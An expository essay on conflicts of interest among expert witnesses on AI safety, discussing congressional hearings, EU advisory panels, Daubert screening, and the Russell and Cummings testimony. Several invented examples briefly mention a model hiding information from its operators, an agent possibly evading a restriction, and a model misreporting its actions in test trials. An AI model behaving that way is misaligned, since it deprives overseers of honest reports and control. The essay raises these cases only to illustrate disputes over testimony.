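# Independence and Incentives of Expert Witnesses on AI Safety

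## What AI experts are asked to do and who pays them

An expert witness on AI safety tells a court, legislature or regulator what an AI system can do, how it might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. These experts include academics, engineers, professional testers and the staff of advocacy groups. Many have ties to someone with a stake in their testimony. An AI company may pay for tests of its own model, a litigant may hire a researcher to criticise that company, and a foundation worried about AI risk may fund a scholar who testifies before a legislative committee. People who run and study these proceedings disagree about how much such ties distort testimony and what to do about it.

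The officials who hear expert testimony are rarely specialists. Suppose a model hid information from its operators during a test. One expert testifies that it will do the same in ordinary use, and another that the test's instructions all but required it. To decide between them on the merits, a juror would have to read the transcripts, understand how the developer trained the model and know how similar models behave under other instructions. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose between conflicting experts, which are to assess the issue yourself or to assess how reliable the experts are. It calls the first extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over anyone who needs to consult them.

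Jurors and legislators who cannot evaluate an expert's claims have to judge the expert instead. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments the experts make against each other, agreement from other experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these are of limited use in an AI case. The arguments rest on technical premises the juror cannot check, and a well-coached witness can look better informed than she is. Both experts probably have good credentials. Track records help once predictions can be checked, but a forecast of catastrophe may not be checkable before the verdict or the vote. Interests are easier to assess, because a juror can understand a consulting contract without knowing how AI models are trained. Goldman counts an expert's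 interests among the things a novice can more easily find out.

### Four settings

**Legislative hearings.** In the US Congress, committees invite witnesses, and the chair, who belongs to the majority party, makes the final decision on the list. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, describes the chair as a gatekeeper. The minority party can insist on its own witnesses for at least one day, though in the Senate the two parties usually settle the list informally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees generally try to hear a range of views but may invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. A Senate committee may reimburse certain expenses, but the witness or an employer bears the cost of the witness's time. That employer could be an AI company, a university or a group that campaigns on the bill under discussion.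 Most people accept the invitation because they value the chance to publicise their views.

Senate committees rarely require an oath at hearings on legislation, but they do so more often when they investigate or consider a nominee, according to a second guide in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. House practice is similar. An unsworn lie to Congress can still be a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Justice Department notes that, for the legislative branch, the false-statement law covers only administrative matters and congressional investigations. A false answer at an ordinary hearing on an AI bill may therefore carry no criminal penalty unless the witness took an oath.

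Legislators ask the questions, often from drafts written by their staff, and sometimes the staff ask them directly. Each House committee member gets five minutes per witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), although a committee can vote to give selected members or staff more time. House witnesses from outside government also file a Truth in Testimony disclosure form. No one at the hearing has the job of challenging the testimony, so if a developer's witness overstates a safety result, a legislator or another witness has to notice and correct it.

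**Advice to regulators.** The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) has the Commission appoint up to 60 experts after a public call, for renewable two-year terms, and pay them for tasks that the AI Office requests. The experts don't swear an oath, but they sign a commitment to act in the public interest and publicly declare their interests and those of close family. The AI Office and national authorities ask the questions, and no opposing party takes part.

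The regulation also bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or holding a contract with one, where the tie could affect their independence. Because the bar covers only providers, an expert paid by a foundation that campaigns for strict AI laws would not be automatically excluded, though the expert would have to declare the interest and the Commission could weigh it. According to the European Commission, most of the 60 current members are academics, and all serve in a personal capacity. Industry has a separate channel, the Advisory Forum. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reported that the forum's 174 members come from companies, academia and civil society.

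**Party experts in lawsuits.** A party expert is an expert witness whom one side of a lawsuit chooses and pays. Such experts now appear in AI disputes such as *Musk v. OpenAI*, over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. In the United States, the hiring side normally pays by the hour, and lawyers' ethics rules in most states forbid a fee that depends on the outcome. The judge first decides whether the testimony is sound enough to admit, partly by considering whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted the method. The expert then testifies under oath. The lawyer who hired the expert asks questions first, and then the opposing lawyer cross-examines. The opposing lawyer has usually had months to study the expert's written report, and a paid expert to help find its weaknesses. A judge can instead name a court-appointed expert, who works for neither side.

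**Commissioned testing.** Much of what officials know about a new model comes from evaluations that the developer requested. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that, under the usual arrangement, the leading AI companies largely decide what outsiders test, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they too have a stake in how this market develops. Some testers take no fee but still depend on the company for access to the model. In a newer arrangement called embedded assessment, outside testers get access inside the company similar to an employee's.

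A developer may cite testers' results in a safety report, which a regulator may rely on and a senator may quote. The EU's AI Office already expects developers to include external evaluation when they assess their riskiest models, and an Illinois law will require yearly third-party audits of large developers from 2028. Testers ordinarily do not swear an oath. The developer's staff can question them at length, but an official who reads the finished report usually has no scheduled opportunity to do so.

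### What independence means

People use "independent" for at least three different things, and an expert can have any one of them without the others.

Financial independence means that the expert's income and wealth do not depend on anyone with a stake in the answer. Fees are the obvious source of dependence, but shares, research grants and a salary from an advocacy group also count. Organisational independence means that nobody with a stake can control the work by picking the questions, holding back the data, editing the report or dismissing the expert for an unwelcome finding. The AI Office asks for both in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, which says that evaluators should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence."

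Intellectual independence means having no prior commitment to an answer. It is the hardest kind of independence to check and the easiest to misdescribe, since anyone who knows enough about AI to be useful will have opinions about it. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly argue that an evaluator may hold values and views about AI as long as they do not settle the finding in advance. A professor who takes no money from anyone, but has argued for ten years that advanced AI will end in disaster, is financially independent and may still be unable to report that a particular model is safe. A professor who has spent ten years mocking such fears may likewise be unable to report that a model is dangerous. By contrast, a tester on a developer's payroll may have an open mind and a contract that guarantees publication.

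Independence of mind also affects how much weight agreement among experts deserves, as Goldman shows with simple probability. If one expert is three times as likely to call a model dangerous when it is dangerous as when it is not, her testimony should triple a listener's odds that the model is dangerous. If a second expert would echo her 80 per cent of the time whether or not she was right, his agreement multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the listener learns nothing from it. His agreement adds weight only if he is more likely to give it when she is right. Five safety researchers who trained in the same group, or five engineers from the same company, may therefore provide little more evidence than one witness.

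A conflict of interest is a tie that could reasonably be expected to influence an expert's judgment, whether or not it does. Bias is the influence itself, which leads the expert to reach or report a different conclusion from the one the evidence would otherwise have led to. An expert can have either without the other. Rules mostly address conflicts because outsiders can see a contract or a shareholding but cannot see how an expert reached a judgment. Experts may not see their own bias either. Goldman points out that interests can distort sincerely held opinions, and Kalkar and colleagues add that biases can unconsciously affect which evidence an expert notices and pursues. Because bias is so hard to detect, there is a case for recusal, or standing aside from a matter because of a conflict. Recusal avoids an argument about the expert's honesty, but it sometimes excludes a good expert who would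 have been fair.

### How an incentive can act

An interested party can affect testimony in four ways. The examples that follow are invented.

Suppose twenty researchers have studied a chatbot, and fifteen think its safeguards are adequate while five do not. A plaintiff's lawyer calls them until she reaches one of the five who speaks well, and the developer's lawyer hires one of the fifteen. The jury hears one expert on each side and could easily conclude that the field is evenly split, when it divides three to one. A committee chair could go further and invite only four of the five critics. This one-sidedness is a selection effect, which arises because a party picks experts who already agree with it. No one has lied or shaded an opinion, and every expert would have said the same thing for free. An oath doesn't prevent the effect, because each witness believes their own testimony.

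An expert's judgment can shift towards the side that hired her, which researchers call an allegiance effect. For example, a developer might hire an engineer who has no opinion yet on whether its coding agent is safe to release. For three months she reads the files that the company's lawyers send her and talks mostly to its staff. When a test result could be either a harmless glitch or an attempt to get around a restriction, she comes to see it as a glitch. She might have come to the other reading if the plaintiff had hired her. This differs from selection, in which a side hires an expert who already agrees with it, because the engineer's conclusion shifted after she was hired.

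Experts who hope to be hired again have a reason to please the client. Suppose a small testing firm earns more than half its revenue from one developer, whose next model is due in four months. In 3 trials out of 50, the current model gave useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. The firm could defensibly call that "limited" or "concerning", and it writes "limited". Kalkar and colleagues expect the hope of further work to encourage this kind of leniency. In litigation, the same hope can lead experts to overstate. Goldman observes that an expert whom defendants regularly hire has an economic interest in testifying strongly for them, because the next engagement depends on how this one goes. An expert whom plaintiffs regularly hire has the same interest in testifying strongly for plaintiffs.

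*Reputation.* A researcher becomes famous for a book predicting that AI agents will soon escape human control, and committees invite him because of it. Then his laboratory finds that a new monitoring method works better than he expected. If he told the next hearing about this, he would lose some readers and perhaps the next invitation. A well-known optimist who found that the method failed would face the same problem. But concern for reputation can also encourage accuracy, since both speak on the public record and a rival may quote them for years if they are wrong.

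People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Some think each side can hire whomever it likes, because the other side will have the means and motive to expose a weak opinion in cross-examination. Others think funders shape what officials hear before any questioning begins, by deciding which researchers get salaries, platforms and invitations. A third group, which includes many professional testers, argues that good testing requires closeness to the companies, since an evaluator without access may miss behaviour that officials need to know about. Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact. Does working for one side change an expert's conclusions, or do the two sides mostly find people who already agree with them? Does the hope of repeat work soften findings? Does a public reputation keep experts accurate, or does it stop them from changing their minds? Can listeners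 correct for an interest that an expert discloses? Could someone without a stake in the outcome choose and pay experts who still have the knowledge and access that make them worth hearing?

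## The view that cross-examination is enough protection

Defenders of party experts argue that courts need paid experts because the work is demanding. To testify about an AI system, an expert may have to read thousands of internal documents, run tests, write a report and spend a day answering the other side's questions under oath, all before the trial starts. People who can do this work have well-paid alternatives, so a court that refused to hear paid experts would hear very few. Those few would also be an unusual group, because someone who works unpaid for three months usually cares a great deal about the answer, and that conviction can distort their judgment as easily as a fee can.

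A lawsuit also gives the opposing lawyer a strong motive to find the expert's mistakes, because finding them may win the case. A neutral reviewer gains little from extra checking. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the leading US case on scientific evidence, the Supreme Court listed cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who was caught having used ChatGPT to help create his report, which hurt his side.

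On this view, the jury can weigh an expert's fee like any other fact. The opposing lawyer reveals the fee during cross-examination, the jurors discount the testimony as they see fit, and the other side's expert supplies whatever the first expert left out.

The same reasoning makes judges wary of findings that come with a claim of independence but no witness to question. For example, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the board's 2023 dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). Testing that claim would have taken a separate trial. She also excluded the decisions of two state attorneys general not to object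 to OpenAI's restructuring, partly because Musk's lawyers would have had nobody to cross-examine about them. A defender of party experts would say she was right, because jurors cannot weigh an "independent" report whose author never appears the way they can weigh a paid expert whom both sides have questioned.

### How a judge screens an expert

In a US federal civil case, a hired expert's written report lists the expert's fee and recent cases. Before the trial, the opposing lawyers usually question the expert under oath in a deposition. If they think the expert's opinion is unsound, they can file a *Daubert* motion to ask the judge to keep some or all of it from the jury.

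The judge decides that motion under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the testimony must meet four further conditions:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
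- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 made two changes. One requires the side offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets all four conditions. That had always been the intended standard, but the committee that drafted the amendment found that many judges were leaving two of the conditions to the jury by treating thin data or a misapplied method as a weakness for cross-examination to expose. The committee called those rulings incorrect. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California accordingly rejected a presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony.

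The amendment also reworded the fourth condition to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. Suppose a tester finds that a model misreported its actions in 4 of 200 trials. She can describe the trials and say what they suggest about similar situations. If she says the model "will deceive its users", a judge now has a clearer basis for stopping her.

Judges often assess whether a method is reliable with the questions the Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert*: whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Measurements of how a model behaves under stated conditions can do fairly well on these questions, but a forecast that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe does badly because nobody knows how often such forecasts are wrong.

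None of the four conditions concerns who is paying the expert. Judges generally treat a financial interest as something for the jury to weigh, and rarely as a reason to exclude the testimony. They come closest to screening for independence when they ask whether an opinion grew out of research the expert did independently of the lawsuit, or whether the expert developed it in order to testify. The same appeals court added this question in 1995, when the *Daubert* case returned to it. The question is useful, but it is only one factor among several.

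Screening can be strict or lenient, even within one court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In *Howard v. Tanium, Inc* (2025), five days before the trial was due to begin, the judge granted a software company's motion to exclude an opposing expert. In *McLaughlin v. Tesla, Inc* (2024), the court allowed an expert to base an opinion about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, partly on internet posts he had reviewed. He could summarise the posts for the jury, including any that supported his view about "mode confusion", in which a driver loses track of what the automation is doing.

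### Fees and the duty to the court

The ban on outcome-dependent fees for experts is old. Such fees are improper under the common law of most jurisdictions, according to the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adapted. The reason is that an expert who collects $200,000 only if the plaintiff wins has nearly the same interest in the verdict as the plaintiff.

The ban makes it harder for people without money to hire experts. A plaintiff's lawyer may work for a share of the winnings, but an expert may not, so the expert's fee has to be raised in advance. In the 1970s a New York antitrust lawyer, Carl Person, argued that the ban was unconstitutional because it stopped clients who could not pay up front from getting experts. A trial judge agreed, but in 1977 a federal appeals court reversed the decision and upheld the ban. The District of Columbia allows an expert's fee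 to depend on winning, but not to be a percentage of the award.

England goes further by giving experts a duty to help the court, under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, that overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Experts address their reports to the court, summarise the instructions they received and sign a statement that they understand this duty. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert. The judge can also order the two sides' experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they disagree on and why.

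These meetings sometimes badly damage a client's case. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a psychologist hired by an injured motorcyclist had first diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. After a telephone call with the other side's expert, she signed a joint statement saying that he did not have it and that she had found him deceitful. He settled for much less than he had hoped and sued her for negligence. The UK Supreme Court let the claim go ahead and abolished experts' immunity from such suits. Some feared that experts would now be afraid to concede points against their own clients. The majority answered that clients pay experts to carry out their duty to the court competently, so an expert's duties to the client and to the court do not conflict.

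The English rules give an honest expert good grounds for resisting a pushy lawyer. It is less clear how they would help with a bias she has not noticed, since she would sign the statement in good faith whether or not she was biased.

### Stuart Russell in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued OpenAI, Altman and others, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), Russell was the only expert Musk's lawyers called to address AI technology directly. OpenAI's lawyers tried to prevent him from testifying.

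His report gave four opinions. The first was that AI is a powerful and transformative technology. The second was that it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social effects unless people learn more about how to control it. The third was that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, despite those risks. The fourth was that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them.

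The judge admitted the first three opinions. OpenAI objected that Russell had not studied its safety practices, but the judge thought the general opinions could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI also called the opinion about incentives mere "say-so", but she pointed to his nearly fifty years in the field and the evidence he cited of massive private investment.

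She excluded the fourth opinion. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt those numbers. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court. She also found under Rule 403 that an opinion resting on unsupported probabilities would carry a risk of unfair prejudice that substantially outweighed its value as evidence. The exclusion is consistent with relying on cross-examination, because OpenAI's lawyers could not have tested a 10 per cent estimate by questioning a man who did not claim to hold it.

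Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April 2026, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that he said many experts consider extinction a real risk, and complained that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. The judge did not deny that there were risks, but said that this case concerned a charitable trust and that a trial about the dangers of AI might come another day. By then her main objection was relevance, which would have applied equally to an unpaid witness.

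Russell testified on 4 May. According to a live courtroom update copied in TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), he described algorithmic discrimination, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and job losses. OpenAI's lawyer objected that he was speculating, and the judge told Musk's side to move on. When Russell mentioned Mythos, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the lawyer had the remark struck from the record. By then Musk's side had used 20 of its 30 minutes, and little of Russell's testimony had concerned OpenAI in particular. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that he also told the jury that the first company to reach AGI would have a very big advantage and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

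OpenAI's cross-examination narrowed the legal relevance of Russell's testimony, according to eWeek, since he had described pressures on the whole industry and had not assessed OpenAI's internal safety policies. It did not have to show that anything he said was wrong. Russell's warning about a race also applied to Musk, who had founded a competitor, xAI. The judge had already remarked on that to the lawyers while the jury was out of the room.

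The jury heard about Russell's pay, which Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI President Discloses His Stake In the Company Is Worth $30 Billion*, considered the most memorable part of his testimony. Reports of the amount differ. Ortutay and O'Brien of the Associated Press reported $5,000 an hour. Business Insider gave the same rate for 40 hours of preparation and said experts in high-profile cases usually charge $500 to $1,000 an hour. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour, Highlights AI Risks*, which does not name its source, added that the rate fell to $1,500 after the first 40 hours. It put the total at about $235,000, or 20 per cent of Russell's income for the year, and said that Musk's family office handled the payments. A courtroom update reposted as AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* also gave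 the lower rate as $1,500, but gave the higher one as $4,000.

The total is consistent with either opening rate. At $5,000 an hour, the first 40 hours would cost $200,000, leaving enough for about 23 more, and Russell's average would be roughly $3,700 an hour. At $4,000, the first 40 hours would cost $160,000, leaving enough for 50 more, and his average would be roughly $2,600. Either way, he earned several times the usual rate. The Associated Press figure is probably the opening rate and not what he earned throughout.

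Russell's record from before the lawsuit suggests that the money did not change his opinion, at least on the matters he testified about. In 2014 he joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in a newspaper article warning that people were not taking the risks of advanced AI seriously enough. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argued that machines more capable than people could escape human control. It also valued human-level AI at around $13,500 trillion, making much the same point about incentives that he later made when testifying for Musk. In March 2023 he and Musk both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. All of this came before Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024. Russell had other interests in those years, since he sold books and ran a philanthropically funded research centre, but no litigant was paying him.

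This looks much more like a selection effect than an allegiance effect. Musk's lawyers wanted someone who would say that racing towards AGI is dangerous, and they hired Russell, a famous scientist who had been saying so for years. The record cannot show how he would have interpreted OpenAI's internal safety files, because nobody asked him to review them. The hiring side sets the scope of an expert's work, and a narrow scope can keep an honest expert from seeing evidence that might have complicated its case.

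The judge's screening also had little to do with independence. She excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophic risk, which he had long expressed without being paid by a litigant. She admitted an estimate that Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had prepared for the lawsuit, which attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. She found that Wazzan had adequately explained the estimate, and wrote that the question was whether his method was unreliable, not whether she agreed with him. Screening under Rule 702 is supposed to work this way, but it can let through the opinion more likely to have been shaped by a client, as it did here.

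The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 after less than two hours of deliberation. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, it found that he had sued too late, so the verdict does not show whether the jurors believed Russell or held his fee against him.

### Missy Cummings and the Tesla litigation

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, has long studied how people use automated vehicles. In October 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, appointed her as a senior adviser. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, wrote on Twitter that her track record was "extremely biased against Tesla". Other critics pointed to her public criticism of Autopilot and her seat on the board of Veoneer, a company that made sensors for driver-assistance systems.

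She later testified for the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, about a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot looked down for his phone, and his car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold the system and done too little to keep drivers attentive or to stop them from using it on unsuitable roads. In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

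The objections to Cummings are stronger against her role as a government adviser than against her role as an expert witness. A board seat at a supplier is a plain conflict of interest for a government adviser, and Tesla had no right to cross-examine her about advice she gave inside the agency, so it could only complain in public. In court, its lawyers could question her about her outside ties and old remarks in front of the jury, and Tesla could easily afford its own experts. This comparison is probably the best argument the Cummings case offers for the adversarial system.

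Her earlier criticism of Tesla is harder to classify. In 2020 she and a colleague at Duke University published tests of three Tesla Model 3 cars and reported that the driver-assistance functions behaved inconsistently. Tesla could call that evidence of a closed mind. A judge applying the 1995 *Daubert* question would count it in her favour, because she did the research before anyone hired her for this lawsuit. Both could be right, because an expert who works on a product for years gains knowledge of it and a position to defend.

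Cummings's testimony gave the opposing lawyers much more to check than Russell's did. She testified about the defendant's own product, so they could compare her opinions with vehicle data, Tesla's manuals and one driver's conduct on one evening. Russell testified about the direction of an entire industry. Whoever pays them, experts on AI risk are hard to catch in an error when they speak in general terms about the future.

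### Where the protection runs out

Cross-examination does little to reveal whether a party chose its witness after consulting other experts who disagreed. US federal rules generally shield the opinions of experts whom a party consults but does not plan to call, except in unusual circumstances, so a lawyer can question the witness at length and never learn about the others. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011) that a court could require a claimant who wanted to switch experts to disclose the first expert's report as a condition of permission. Defenders of the American rule reasonably worry that lawyers would stop seeking candid advice if they had to disclose every unfavorable opinion.

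The case for cross-examination also assumes that each side has an expert. The US Supreme Court relied on that assumption in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), when it allowed psychiatrists to predict at a Texas death-penalty hearing that the defendant would be violent again. The American Psychiatric Association had told the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times in three. The majority trusted the adversarial process to sort good predictions from bad, with juries hearing the defendant's doctors as well as the state's. Two years later, in *Ake v. Oklahoma*, the Court held that a state using such testimony in a capital case must provide a psychiatrist for a defendant who cannot afford one.

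Civil litigants have no similar general right. At a typical $750 an hour, 60 hours of an expert's time costs $45,000, before any testing. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings often advance that money, as defenders of the system point out, so a family with a strong claim over a death can usually find an expert, but a user who lost $20,000 usually can't. Money may not be enough, because many of the people who know a leading AI model best work for its developer or have signed confidentiality agreements. Defenders reply, with some justification, that a court can order the company to hand over internal documents and make its engineers answer questions under oath, which may give a plaintiff's expert a better view of the model than any academic has.

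Another problem is that jurors have to choose between experts without having their training. Learned Hand, later a celebrated judge, raised this objection in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901, and experiments partly support it. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) had 248 people eligible for jury service read about a trial in which an expert described his own study, which was either sound or seriously flawed. Participants rated the evidence lower when the study lacked a control group, but not when it had a confounding factor or when the experimenter could have biased the results. Confounding and experimenter bias are the kinds of flaw that matter in a disputed AI evaluation.

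An opposing expert may not solve this problem. Levett and Kovera (2008) found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling a valid study from a flawed one. In a later experiment by Austin and Kovera (2015), cross-examination by a lawyer who understood the science helped mock jurors notice a missing control group. That result supports the defenders, but it depends on a lawyer who has found the flaw and can explain it. Defenders add that a jury faced with a court-appointed expert would have the same difficulty and only one opinion to go on. They also note that Rule 702 requires the judge to assess expert testimony before the jury hears it. Judges are not AI researchers either, but they have the reports, the depositions and time to read them.

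The view is weakest outside the courtroom. In July 2023 Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee on AI alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent scientist concerned about AI risk. Russell warned the senators about losing control of AI systems more capable than people. No judge checked beforehand whether he had a sufficient basis for this warning, and no opposing lawyer questioned him. Amodei faced no such test either, although he ran a company that the senators were considering regulating. Less than three years later, a federal judge would not let nine jurors hear Russell's opinion that AI could become catastrophic. The senators had heard his warning without any of the safeguards that are supposed to make interested testimony safe, even though their decisions could affect far more people.

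Some defenders accept this and confine their argument to the courts. Others reply that a hearing does not decide anyone's liability, and that senators can call rival witnesses, send written questions afterwards and change their minds next year. All of that is true, but someone has to want to take those steps. A committee can also borrow from the courts by requiring an oath or giving a lawyer time to question witnesses. In 2018, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Republican majority hired a prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, to ask questions at the hearing on sexual assault allegations against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. But the majority chose her, whereas in a lawsuit the cross-examiner works for the side that the testimony would hurt. A committee chair has no obligation to give that side a questioner.

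## The view that funders shape what officials hear

Critics of expert funding think most of the damage happens before a witness testifies. A researcher can appear before a committee only if someone has paid her to study the subject and someone has thought to invite her. A funder can therefore change what officials hear without asking anyone to misstate an opinion. It can keep some researchers in the field and not others, introduce those it funds to legislative staff, and reward work on the dangers or benefits it cares about most.

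People make this argument about two kinds of funder. One is the technology industry, which employs many AI researchers and sponsors much of the academic work on AI. The other is philanthropy concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, above all Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics of industry money usually want stricter AI laws. Some critics of the safety philanthropies oppose new laws, while others want Congress to concentrate on harms that AI is already causing. People in each camp tend to think that funding influences the other camp's experts, but to trust the expertise of their own.

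### Who spoke at the Senate's AI hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach noted each witness's employer and field, then sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses and senators often said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies need to lead it to protect American values. In her view, these ideas made strong regulation look futile or unpatriotic.

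Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and says ten of sixteen came from it. But 21 people testified, and she labels them in her appendix as follows.

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| No technology industry label | 8 |

The industry's share is therefore 38 per cent on the narrowest count, 52 per cent with the mixed labels and 62 per cent with the former insiders. Only the last figure comes close to ten in sixteen, and it includes William Saunders, who left OpenAI and criticised it before the Senate. The mixed group includes Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a pause in advanced AI development. Even the eight people with a pure industry label had different interests. Three ran small companies that sell deepfake detection tools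 and could gain customers from a strict law. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong, although the list includes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and nobody from a trade union or consumer group.

It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September. She also writes that senators took up the link between AI and American values after industry witnesses had made it, but her example, Senator Chris Coons, spoke at the first hearing, and the fullest industry statement she quotes comes from the fifth. The senators could have picked up these ideas from companies in private, or from newspapers. One of her most extravagant examples of optimism comes from Stuart Russell,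 who wanted tighter regulation but told the senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, close to the estimate in his book. The hearings show that executives, academics and senators shared some assumptions, but Leach's method cannot show that those assumptions came from the industry.

Invitations offer firmer evidence, because the committee publishes its list. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) records a hearing in May 2025, when the Republican majority was trying to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The four witnesses came from the US Chamber of Commerce, the free-market R Street Institute, the venture capital firm General Catalyst and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, opened by warning that heavy-handed rules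 might stop the next great American company from succeeding. Three of the four witnesses worked for organisations likely to agree. The funders of those three organisations had paid for the people he could call on, though they probably didn't need to persuade him.

### Company ties that experts did not list

In February 2024 Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, invited 22 academics to a private roundtable on AI at the Capitol. He had said he wanted some "objectivity" from people who did not run technology companies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna's AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* reported that 15 of the 22 had ties to large technology companies that Khanna had not disclosed. His office did not respond to the Project's request for comment. The House's disclosure form did not apply because the roundtable was not a hearing.

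The project defined a tie very broadly. It counted anyone who had worked or consulted for a large technology company, had received research money from the industry, or had links to any organisation that had taken money from such a company or from a technology executive. Some of the ties were substantial. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had been chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, consulted for Meta. Kristian Lum, then at the University of Chicago, announced within days of the roundtable that she had joined Google DeepMind.

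Other ties were remote. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, made the list because he had been a postdoctoral scholar at an institute that began with gifts from Microsoft. Lawrence Lessig made it partly because he had founded Creative Commons, a copyright-licensing organisation that technology companies support. He replied that he had stopped chairing it in 2007 and had raised no money for it since. The "15 of 22" figure does not show that, for about six of the 15, the main tie was to an organisation that had taken the money and not to a company.

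Several of those named defended their funding. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor whose research programme received $690,000 from Microsoft, said that the money was an unrestricted gift with no obligations and that academics should use industry resources for research that benefits the public. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI said that his organisation took no money from companies and that its philanthropic funders had never influenced its research agenda. This addresses concerns about technology companies, but a critic of safety philanthropy would want to know more about the philanthropic money, because Open Philanthropy has been one of the centre's main funders. The Tech Transparency Project itself began as the Google Transparency Project. Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, confirmed in 2016 that it had helped to fund the project.

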